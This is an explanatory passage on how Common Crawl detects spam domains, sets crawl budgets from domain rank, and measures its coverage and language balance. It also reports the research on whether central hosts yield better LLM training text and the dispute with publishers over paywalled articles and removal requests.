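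Common Crawl responded by limiting the number of subdomains it crawls per domain, and by trying to detect and block the worst clusters. These clusters change so quickly that there is almost no training data for a classifier, so Nagel looks for imbalances between a domain's number of subdomains and its rank. A domain with hundreds of thousands of subdomains and a very low rank is suspicious, whereas a popular blogging service has millions of subdomains but also ranks near the top.

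One simple test multiplies a domain's harmonic centrality rank by its number of known subdomains. In a 2021 domain graph, 6suqmv2.site had the highest product, with a rank of 33,827,380 and 993,576 subdomains. WordPress.com had almost six times as many subdomains but ranked 18th, so its product was about 316,000 times smaller. Once the test has found a few members of a cluster, the rest are easy to find because the members link to one another.

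The test is safest when it blocks only sites with extremely high products, because a low threshold would also block many legitimate sites. For example, a small web host ranked 30 millionth with 100 subdomains would have a product 28 times that of WordPress.com. Nagel reports that simple heuristics like this one worked with little supervision, but gives no error rates.

Another approach is to start from a list of trusted sites or known spam sites and spread a score along the links. In the reply to Bertasi, Nagel explained that this is difficult in practice because the lists have to be very clean. Large, reputable domains may link to spam, and spam sites that work one month are gone the next.

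### From ranks to crawl budgets

Common Crawl uses each graph release to guide its next three crawls. A domain's rank affects which sitemaps and home pages Common Crawl samples for new URLs, and it sets the domain's crawl budget. Common Crawl also estimates scores for individual pages by spreading the domain's score over them according to their links.

Nagel gives these limits for 2022:

| Limit | Top-ranked domains | Domains below rank 64 million, or not seen before |
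|---|---|---|
| URLs per domain | 35 million | 1,000 |
| URLs per host | 150,000 | 800 |
| Subdomains | 500,000 | 6 |

Between these extremes, the limits fall on a logarithmic scale.

Like the delay between requests, these limits favour sites with many hosts. A top-ranked domain needs at least 234 hosts to reach its limit of 35 million URLs. But even WordPress.com, which had 5.9 million known subdomains in 2021, could have had only about 8% of them in one crawl.

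The limit on subdomains matters more than the limit on pages for spam in the tail. The 2017 cluster of 70,000 domains averaged 800 pages per domain, so a cap of 1,000 would not have reduced that average. But a limit of six subdomains per domain would have left at most 420,000 hosts to look up.

The graph is built from pages that CCBot has already fetched, so past budgets influence future ranks. A site that gets few links from crawled pages ranks low and gets a small budget, and the sites it links to benefit less from it. The rankings change slowly. In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Malte Ostendorff of Common Crawl compared host ranks up to about 15 months apart and found correlations between 0.85 and 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order.

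### Do central sites have better training text?

The main purpose of Ostendorff's October 2026 paper was to test whether these budgets suit people who train language models. They discard most of the pages they download, so a crawler that fetched more of what they keep would save work.

For the main sample, Ostendorff extracted the text from 224 random WARC files of CC-MAIN-2024-10 and kept hosts with at least three documents, which left 3.01 million documents on 532,628 hosts. Ten classifiers from four projects that build or filter training data (DCLM, FineWeb-Edu, Nemotron-CC and GneissWeb) then scored every document. Six predict how useful a text is for training, and four score it for a topic such as science or medicine. In the study, "quality" means a classifier's score, which is only a proxy for how much a page would improve a model.

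Ostendorff first measured how much of the variation in scores lies between hosts rather than among the pages of one host, and found 43% to 62%, depending on the classifier. Choosing hosts well could therefore make a large difference, but good hosts still have many poor pages.

The next step simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the pages in the sample and had to choose which hosts to crawl first. Ordering hosts by harmonic centrality yielded 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as a random order. An ideal order, based on each host's true share of high-quality pages, yielded 4.0 to 8.0 times as many. The centrality order also cut the number of top-level domains in the result from 422 to 223.

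The result below 1 came from DCLM's classifier and probably reflects the classifier more than centrality. Although the classifier was trained on English text, it gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005. Its scores had a correlation of -0.083 with centrality across all hosts, but +0.064 among English hosts alone. The strongest correlation among English hosts was FineWeb-Edu's +0.237, which is still weak.

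A separate simulation tested how deeply to crawl each host, with four ways to spend the same budget:

- Take the same small number of pages from every host.
- Crawl hosts completely in order of harmonic centrality.
- Take three pages from each host, score them, and then crawl the hosts with the best samples completely.
- Crawl hosts completely in order of their true quality, which a real crawler could not know.

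Sampling three pages from each host worked nearly as well as knowing the host's true quality. Sampling found up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as equal treatment when the budget was small, and 1.7 times as many when it was large. Centrality did barely better than equal treatment. The quality of the three pages had a correlation of only 0.53 with that of the host's other pages, but this was enough to pick out many of the best hosts.

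For 5.65 million hosts in CC-MAIN-2024-10, Ostendorff then compared the share of known URLs that CCBot had fetched with the share of fetched pages that passed GneissWeb's quality filter. The correlation was -0.08, close to zero partly because CCBot had fetched almost all the known URLs of most hosts, so the fetched share varied little. The least-crawled hosts had the highest pass rates, with a median of 20%, against 4% for hosts that CCBot had crawled almost completely. Five other crawls from 2021 to 2024 showed the same pattern, with correlations from -0.057 to -0.151.

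From these figures, Ostendorff estimated that CCBot had not fetched 58 million high-quality pages even though it had their URLs. About 62% of these pages were on 369,534 hosts (6.5% of the total) that had below-median coverage but were in the top tenth for quality. News publishers and scholarly repositories were prominent among the hosts that Ostendorff could categorise. Sites in the .uk domain accounted for 23% of the missing pages.

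The estimate of 58 million pages is much less certain than the correlation. It is based on the assumption that a host's unfetched pages would pass at the same rate as its fetched ones, so a host with 1,000 unfetched URLs and a pass rate of 20% contributes 200 pages. But CCBot does not pick URLs at random, and some known URLs may lead to dead pages or to paths that robots.txt blocks, so the true number could well be lower.

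The simulations have a similar limitation, because they only reorder pages that CCBot had already fetched. A live crawler would also have to wait between requests, revisit pages that change and discover new sites. Centrality may be more useful for discovery, since a host with poor text can still link to good pages elsewhere, but the study did not test this.

Ostendorff trained no language models either, but cites earlier work that did. In Craw4LLM, a 2025 study by Yu, Liu and Xiong, training data from a simulated crawler that favoured pages with many incoming links reached 69.5% of the performance of an ideal selection. Random crawling reached 78.1%, and crawling guided by a quality classifier reached 95.3%. DCLM divided documents into five groups by PageRank and found no group better than a random sample. Neither experiment used harmonic centrality, but both results are consistent with Ostendorff's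 simulations.

Ostendorff does not regard the mismatch as a defect. Common Crawl set out to collect a broad sample of the web for many kinds of users, and training data is only one use. A crawler that followed the classifiers would fetch less from the languages, regions and kinds of writing that they score poorly, so every user would have fewer of those pages. Ostendorff suggests reserving part of the budget for broad exploration, but has not tested this.

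## What the archives contain and what they miss

The October 2026 archive has 15% fewer pages than the one from September 2019, but 55% more data. The table gives sizes before compression. Most of the figures come from Common Crawl's release announcements. Those for December 2013 come from Wikipedia's article on Common Crawl.

| Crawl | Pages (billions) | Uncompressed size (TiB) | Average per page (KiB) |
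|---|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | 2.3 | 148 | 69 |
| September 2019 | 2.55 | 240 | 101 |
| January 2021 | 3.4 | 350 | 111 |
| May 2022 | 3.45 | 420 | 131 |
| April 2024 | 2.7 | 386 | 154 |
| February 2025 | 2.6 | 402 | 166 |
| April 2025 | 2.74 | 468 | 183 |
| October 2025 | 2.61 | 468 | 193 |
| October 2026 | 2.16 | 371.19 | 185 |

The number of pages goes up and down. Common Crawl attributes this to the supply of seed URLs, the rules for revisiting pages and problems in running the crawler. The average page, however, has become much larger.

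Part of that growth comes from a change in the crawler. CCBot truncates any response above a size limit, because some responses, such as internet radio streams, never end. According to Common Crawl's *Errata*, the limit was 1 MiB until March 2025 and has been 5 MiB since CC-MAIN-2025-13. The new limit probably explains much of the 17 KiB by which the average page grew between February and April 2025. But the average page had already grown by 65 KiB since 2019 under the old limit, so most of the increase must have another cause, presumably heavier HTML.

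Truncated pages can be hard to spot in older archives. The indexes have flagged them only since CC-MAIN-2019-47, and the WARC files up to CC-MAIN-2019-30 do not always mark them. Common Crawl advises users of those files to be suspicious of any page of exactly 1,048,576 bytes (1 MiB). Page size does not help identify pages that were truncated because CCBot ran out of time or lost the connection.

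### Captures, URLs and new URLs

The table counts captures, and CCBot sometimes fetches the same URL twice in one crawl. These repeats add little to the totals. Percentages in Common Crawl's statistics for December 2025 imply about 2.169 billion captures of 2.158 billion URLs, a difference of 0.5%. Repeats are much more common on a few sites, such as victoriassecret.com, which had 138,502 captures of 80,891 URLs.

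Repeats across crawls matter far more. By early 2023 the collection held 240 billion captures of 70 billion different URLs, according to Nagel, so adding up the page counts of all the archives would have given more than three times the number of different URLs.

Common Crawl also reports how many of a crawl's URLs no earlier crawl had fetched. *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Çelikkanat, Ostendorff and Stewart, 2025) gives 747 million, or 29% of that archive. In September 2019 Common Crawl counted 1.0 billion, or 39%, close to the share in October 2026. A new URL may not have new content, because many sites serve the same page at several addresses that differ only in an optional parameter.

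### Why there is no percentage of the web

The web has no fixed size against which to measure Common Crawl's share. Servers build many pages on request, and the result can depend on URL parameters, cookies or the visitor's country. An online calendar with a "next month" link can produce new URLs forever. When Allison (2025), in *CC as % of the web?*, asked the mailing list what share Common Crawl has, Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied, "0%, to quite a few decimal places". Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, added that a crawler that simply tries to fetch more pages often ends up in an endless supply of unhelpful ones.

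A coverage percentage is meaningful only for a defined set of URLs, such as those in one site's sitemap. Common Crawl suggests sitemaps as one way to measure coverage of a site, if they are accurate, but many sites have none. In a reply to *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?* (Behrendt, 2022), Nagel wrote that CCBot got URLs from the sitemaps of about 12 million domains but crawled more than 30 million domains.

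### Estimating the coverage of domains

The overlap between successive crawls gives another estimate of coverage. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking what share of the next catch is marked. If each crawl took a random 60% of a fixed set of domains, about 60% of the domains in one crawl would also appear in the next.

Real domains come and go, and CCBot returns to some much more reliably than others. Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, therefore divide the population into a stable core and a changing "shell". Their formula for the overlap is

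g(Δt) = κ + (1 − κ)cα^Δt

- g(Δt) is the share of one crawl's domains that appear again in a later crawl.
- Δt is the time between the two crawls, counted in crawls.
- κ (kappa) is the core's share of the population. The model assumes that core domains never disappear and that every crawl captures them.
- c is the coverage of the shell, meaning the share of its domains that one crawl captures.
- α (alpha) is the share of shell domains that survive from one crawl to the next.

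Suppose that κ is 0.4, c is 0.78 and α is 0.9 (an arbitrary value). Two successive crawls would then share 82% of their domains, and two monthly crawls a year apart would share 53%. The overlap would never fall below 40%, however long the gap.

Paris and colleagues fitted the model to 51 crawls from 2020 to 2025, using the overlap between pairs of crawls and the "discovery curve", the number of different domains in a run of successive crawls. The curve climbs more slowly with each crawl because fewer of the domains are new. Without a core, the model could not fit both measurements. The overlaps suggested that domains last a long time, because domains that keep coming back make up most of the overlap, while the discovery curve suggested faster turnover. With a core, both measurements gave a κ of about 0.4.

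They still disagreed about c, which Paris and colleagues put at about 0.78. The likely reason is that the shell is itself a mixture, which would fit with Common Crawl giving domains very different crawl budgets according to their rank. Paris and colleagues leave a version of the model that accounts for rank to later work.

The formula is also slightly inconsistent with the paper's definitions. It has the overlap level off at κ, the core's share of the population, but by those definitions it should level off at the core's share of a crawl. That share is larger because a crawl contains the whole core but only part of the shell. If the 0.4 from the overlaps is really the core's share of a crawl, and c is 0.78, the core makes up only about 34% of the population.

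With a κ of 0.4 and a c of 0.78, each crawl would capture about 87% of the domains in the population. A domain counts as captured even if CCBot fetched only one of its pages, so a single article would be enough for Wikipedia to count.

The population is also limited to domains that CCBot has a real chance of capturing. CCBot captured 38.5 million domains in October 2025, which at 87% coverage implies a population of about 44 million. The web graph for August to October 2025 has 97.7 million domains, many of which CCBot may know only from links. Coverage measured against the graph was 39%.

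Nobody has published a comparable estimate for Common Crawl's pages. The closest estimate is for the German Academic Web, a separate collection of crawls starting from about 150 university sites. Paris, Paris and Baumann (2026), in *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage from Longitudinal Set Intersections*, used a model without a core and estimated that each crawl captured 46% of the URLs it could have reached. About 27% of URLs disappeared each year. When Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano added a core to the model for this collection, the core contained only 6% of URLs. The crawler and sites differ, so these figures don't transfer to Common Crawl, but they are a good reason not to apply the 0.4 to pages.

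### Pages that CCBot cannot or may not fetch

CCBot became the most widely blocked scraper among the 1,000 most popular websites in the year to November 2025, ahead of OpenAI's GPTBot, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. The article gives no percentage for CCBot, but it reports that 35.7% of those sites blocked GPTBot in August 2024, up from 5% a year earlier. CCBot's share is probably similar or higher.

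Popular sites have more reason than most to block crawlers, so the rate among all 41 million hosts could be very different. Common Crawl archives robots.txt files, which would allow a much broader count. Even that count would miss some blocks, because many sites rely on a content delivery network, a company that serves their pages from its own machines. Mohanadasan (2026) warns in *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI* that the network may turn CCBot away without the site owner knowing. Since July 2025, one of these companies, Cloudflare, has also let its customers charge CCBot and other AI crawlers for access.

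CCBot does not log in anywhere, so it cannot reach members-only pages. Nagel says a significant part of the web, social media, is missing because of robots.txt rules.

Pages that depend on JavaScript cause a less visible gap. CCBot saves the server's first response and does not run its scripts. In the reply to Allison, Thompson pointed out that a browser may make dozens or even hundreds of further requests before the page looks as it does to visitors. If the text arrives in response to one of those requests, Common Crawl has a successful capture with little or no text.

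CCBot also leaves out images, style sheets and video, which matters most for sites that consist mainly of such files. Nagel, replying to Behrendt, recalled discussing with Common Crawl's founder, Gil Elbaz, whether YouTube was worth crawling. A crawl includes a few hundred thousand YouTube pages, a tiny fraction of the site, and each contains only some metadata, a little text and perhaps a few links.

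YouTube also illustrates the limits on large sites, which come from crawl budgets and the delay between requests. Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented. These are some of the counts for December 2025:

| Registered domain | Captures | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| blogspot.com | 19,366,654 | 243,824 |
| wikipedia.org | 4,326,288 | 368 |
| noblenet.org | 462,412 | 26 |
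| youtube.com | 273,565 | 11 |
| github.com | 248,995 | 42 |
| amazon.com | 201,379 | 82 |

Common Crawl captured more pages from noblenet.org, which belongs to a network of libraries north of Boston, than from YouTube. The number of captures from a site is therefore a poor guide to its size or popularity.

### Languages and regions

English accounted for 46.6% of pages in 2022, up from 44.0% in 2018, according to Nagel. Russian fell from 9.3% to 5.9% over the same period. German made up 5.6% of pages in 2022, Chinese and Japanese 4.7% each, French 4.5% and Spanish 4.4%. Malayalam, which has tens of millions of speakers, made up 0.02%.

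Many other languages are just as scarce. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* uses Common Crawl's official statistics to count 122 languages that each had less than 0.1% of the pages in the August 2026 archive, CC-MAIN-2026-34. The 1.7 billion in the title is much less reliable, because Keenable has speaker numbers for only seven of the 122. Common Crawl's statistics depend on CLD2, a program that guesses the language of each page, so a language that CLD2 does not recognise can't appear in them.

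Nagel suggests three reasons why English may be overrepresented:

- CCBot asks for English in its request headers.
- The crawler runs in Northern Virginia, and some sites choose a language from the visitor's location.
- Sites near the crawler respond faster, which favours them.

The evidence for the third reason is mixed. In Nagel's measurements, 100 KiB took 651 milliseconds to fetch from .us sites and 1,838 from .cn sites. But the .cn pages were less than half the size, so the times per page were much closer, at 895 and 1,157 milliseconds. That difference of about a quarter of a second is small compared with CCBot's 5-second delay between requests.

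It isn't clear how much Common Crawl overrepresents English overall. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, slightly above its share of Common Crawl's pages in 2022. One figure counts websites and the other counts pages, and they come from different years, but they don't suggest that English is much more common in the crawl than on the web. English is clearly overrepresented relative to the number of people who speak it. Common Crawl has asked volunteers to contribute links in other languages, which it adds to its seeds.

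The regional balance is harder to measure. Common Crawl assigns pages to continents by top-level domain, which works for .fr or .jp but not for .com or .net.

A faulty configuration in its exclusion list also caused Common Crawl to leave out large parts of several countries' webs from 22 September 2022 until 27 October 2023. *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded* lists 23 blocked domain endings, including .co.uk, .org.uk, .com.br, .com.au, .co.jp, .com.mx, .com.tr and .co.za. The affected archives lie between CC-MAIN-2022-40 and CC-MAIN-2023-40. Anyone who uses them to study British companies or Brazilian news will find gaps caused by this error rather than by the sites themselves.

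The mistake can distort other statistics too. Nagel's language shares for 2022 and the 51 crawls behind the coverage model both include archives from the affected period. The model assumes that domains that disappear never come back, so it would treat a blocked domain either as one that CCBot kept missing or as one that died and was replaced by a new one.

### The paywall and removal dispute

On 4 November 2025 *The Atlantic* published an investigation by Alex Reisner, who had found millions of articles from subscription publications in the archives. According to PPC Land, the articles came from *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times*, *The Atlantic* itself and others.

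Many news sites with paywalls send the full article to every visitor, along with a script that checks for a subscription and hides the text from anyone without one. CCBot never runs the script, so it saves the whole article. If a site checks for a subscription on its own server and sends only a preview, CCBot saves only the preview.

Skrenta replied the same day in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), where Common Crawl states that CCBot does not go behind paywalls, log in to websites or use any method designed to evade restrictions. This doesn't contradict Reisner on the technical facts. CCBot treats these sites like any others and still collects text that the publisher meant only for subscribers. Reisner and Common Crawl disagree over whether that counts as going behind a paywall.

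Common Crawl's account of removals is hard to reconcile with what Reisner found in its archives. *The New York Times* asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers, made a similar request a year later. In December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the alliance that about 50% of its members' content had been removed. Other publishers heard figures of up to 80%. Reisner still found large numbers of their articles, and the files' timestamps gave no sign that anyone had altered the stored content since 2016.

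Common Crawl's public search tool returned "no captures" for nytimes.com in every crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contain *Times* articles. Reisner found similarly wrong results for more than 1,000 other domains. At least one publisher had concluded from the tool that its content was gone.

Skrenta denies that Common Crawl misled anyone. He says that Common Crawl cannot edit WARC files after publication without breaking their integrity, so it leaves the URLs out of later crawls and hides them in its public tools and indexes. He adds that a "no captures" result reflects how Common Crawl generates its indexes, not what it stores. His reply largely confirms Reisner's finding that the articles are still in the archives, but it does not explain the lawyer's 50% figure.

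Hiding an index entry stops people from looking up a single article, but developers can still get the article by downloading whole WARC files, as many who build training datasets do. Deleting the article would be laborious but possible. Removing a record shifts every later record in the file, so Common Crawl would have to rewrite the file and correct the positions in its indexes. Because Common Crawl scatters each site's pages across an archive, a request from one large publisher could affect most of the 100,000 files in every crawl.

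Common Crawl now publishes a register of the legal opt-out requests it receives, which researchers can use to check whether a "no captures" result is reliable. Publishers still object to Common Crawl's practices. In 2026 the News/Media Alliance accused it of failing to honour removal requests, in *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*. *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content* (Southern, 2026) reported that in June the trade association Digital Content Next sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Common Crawl stop the scraping and remove protected material from its existing datasets.
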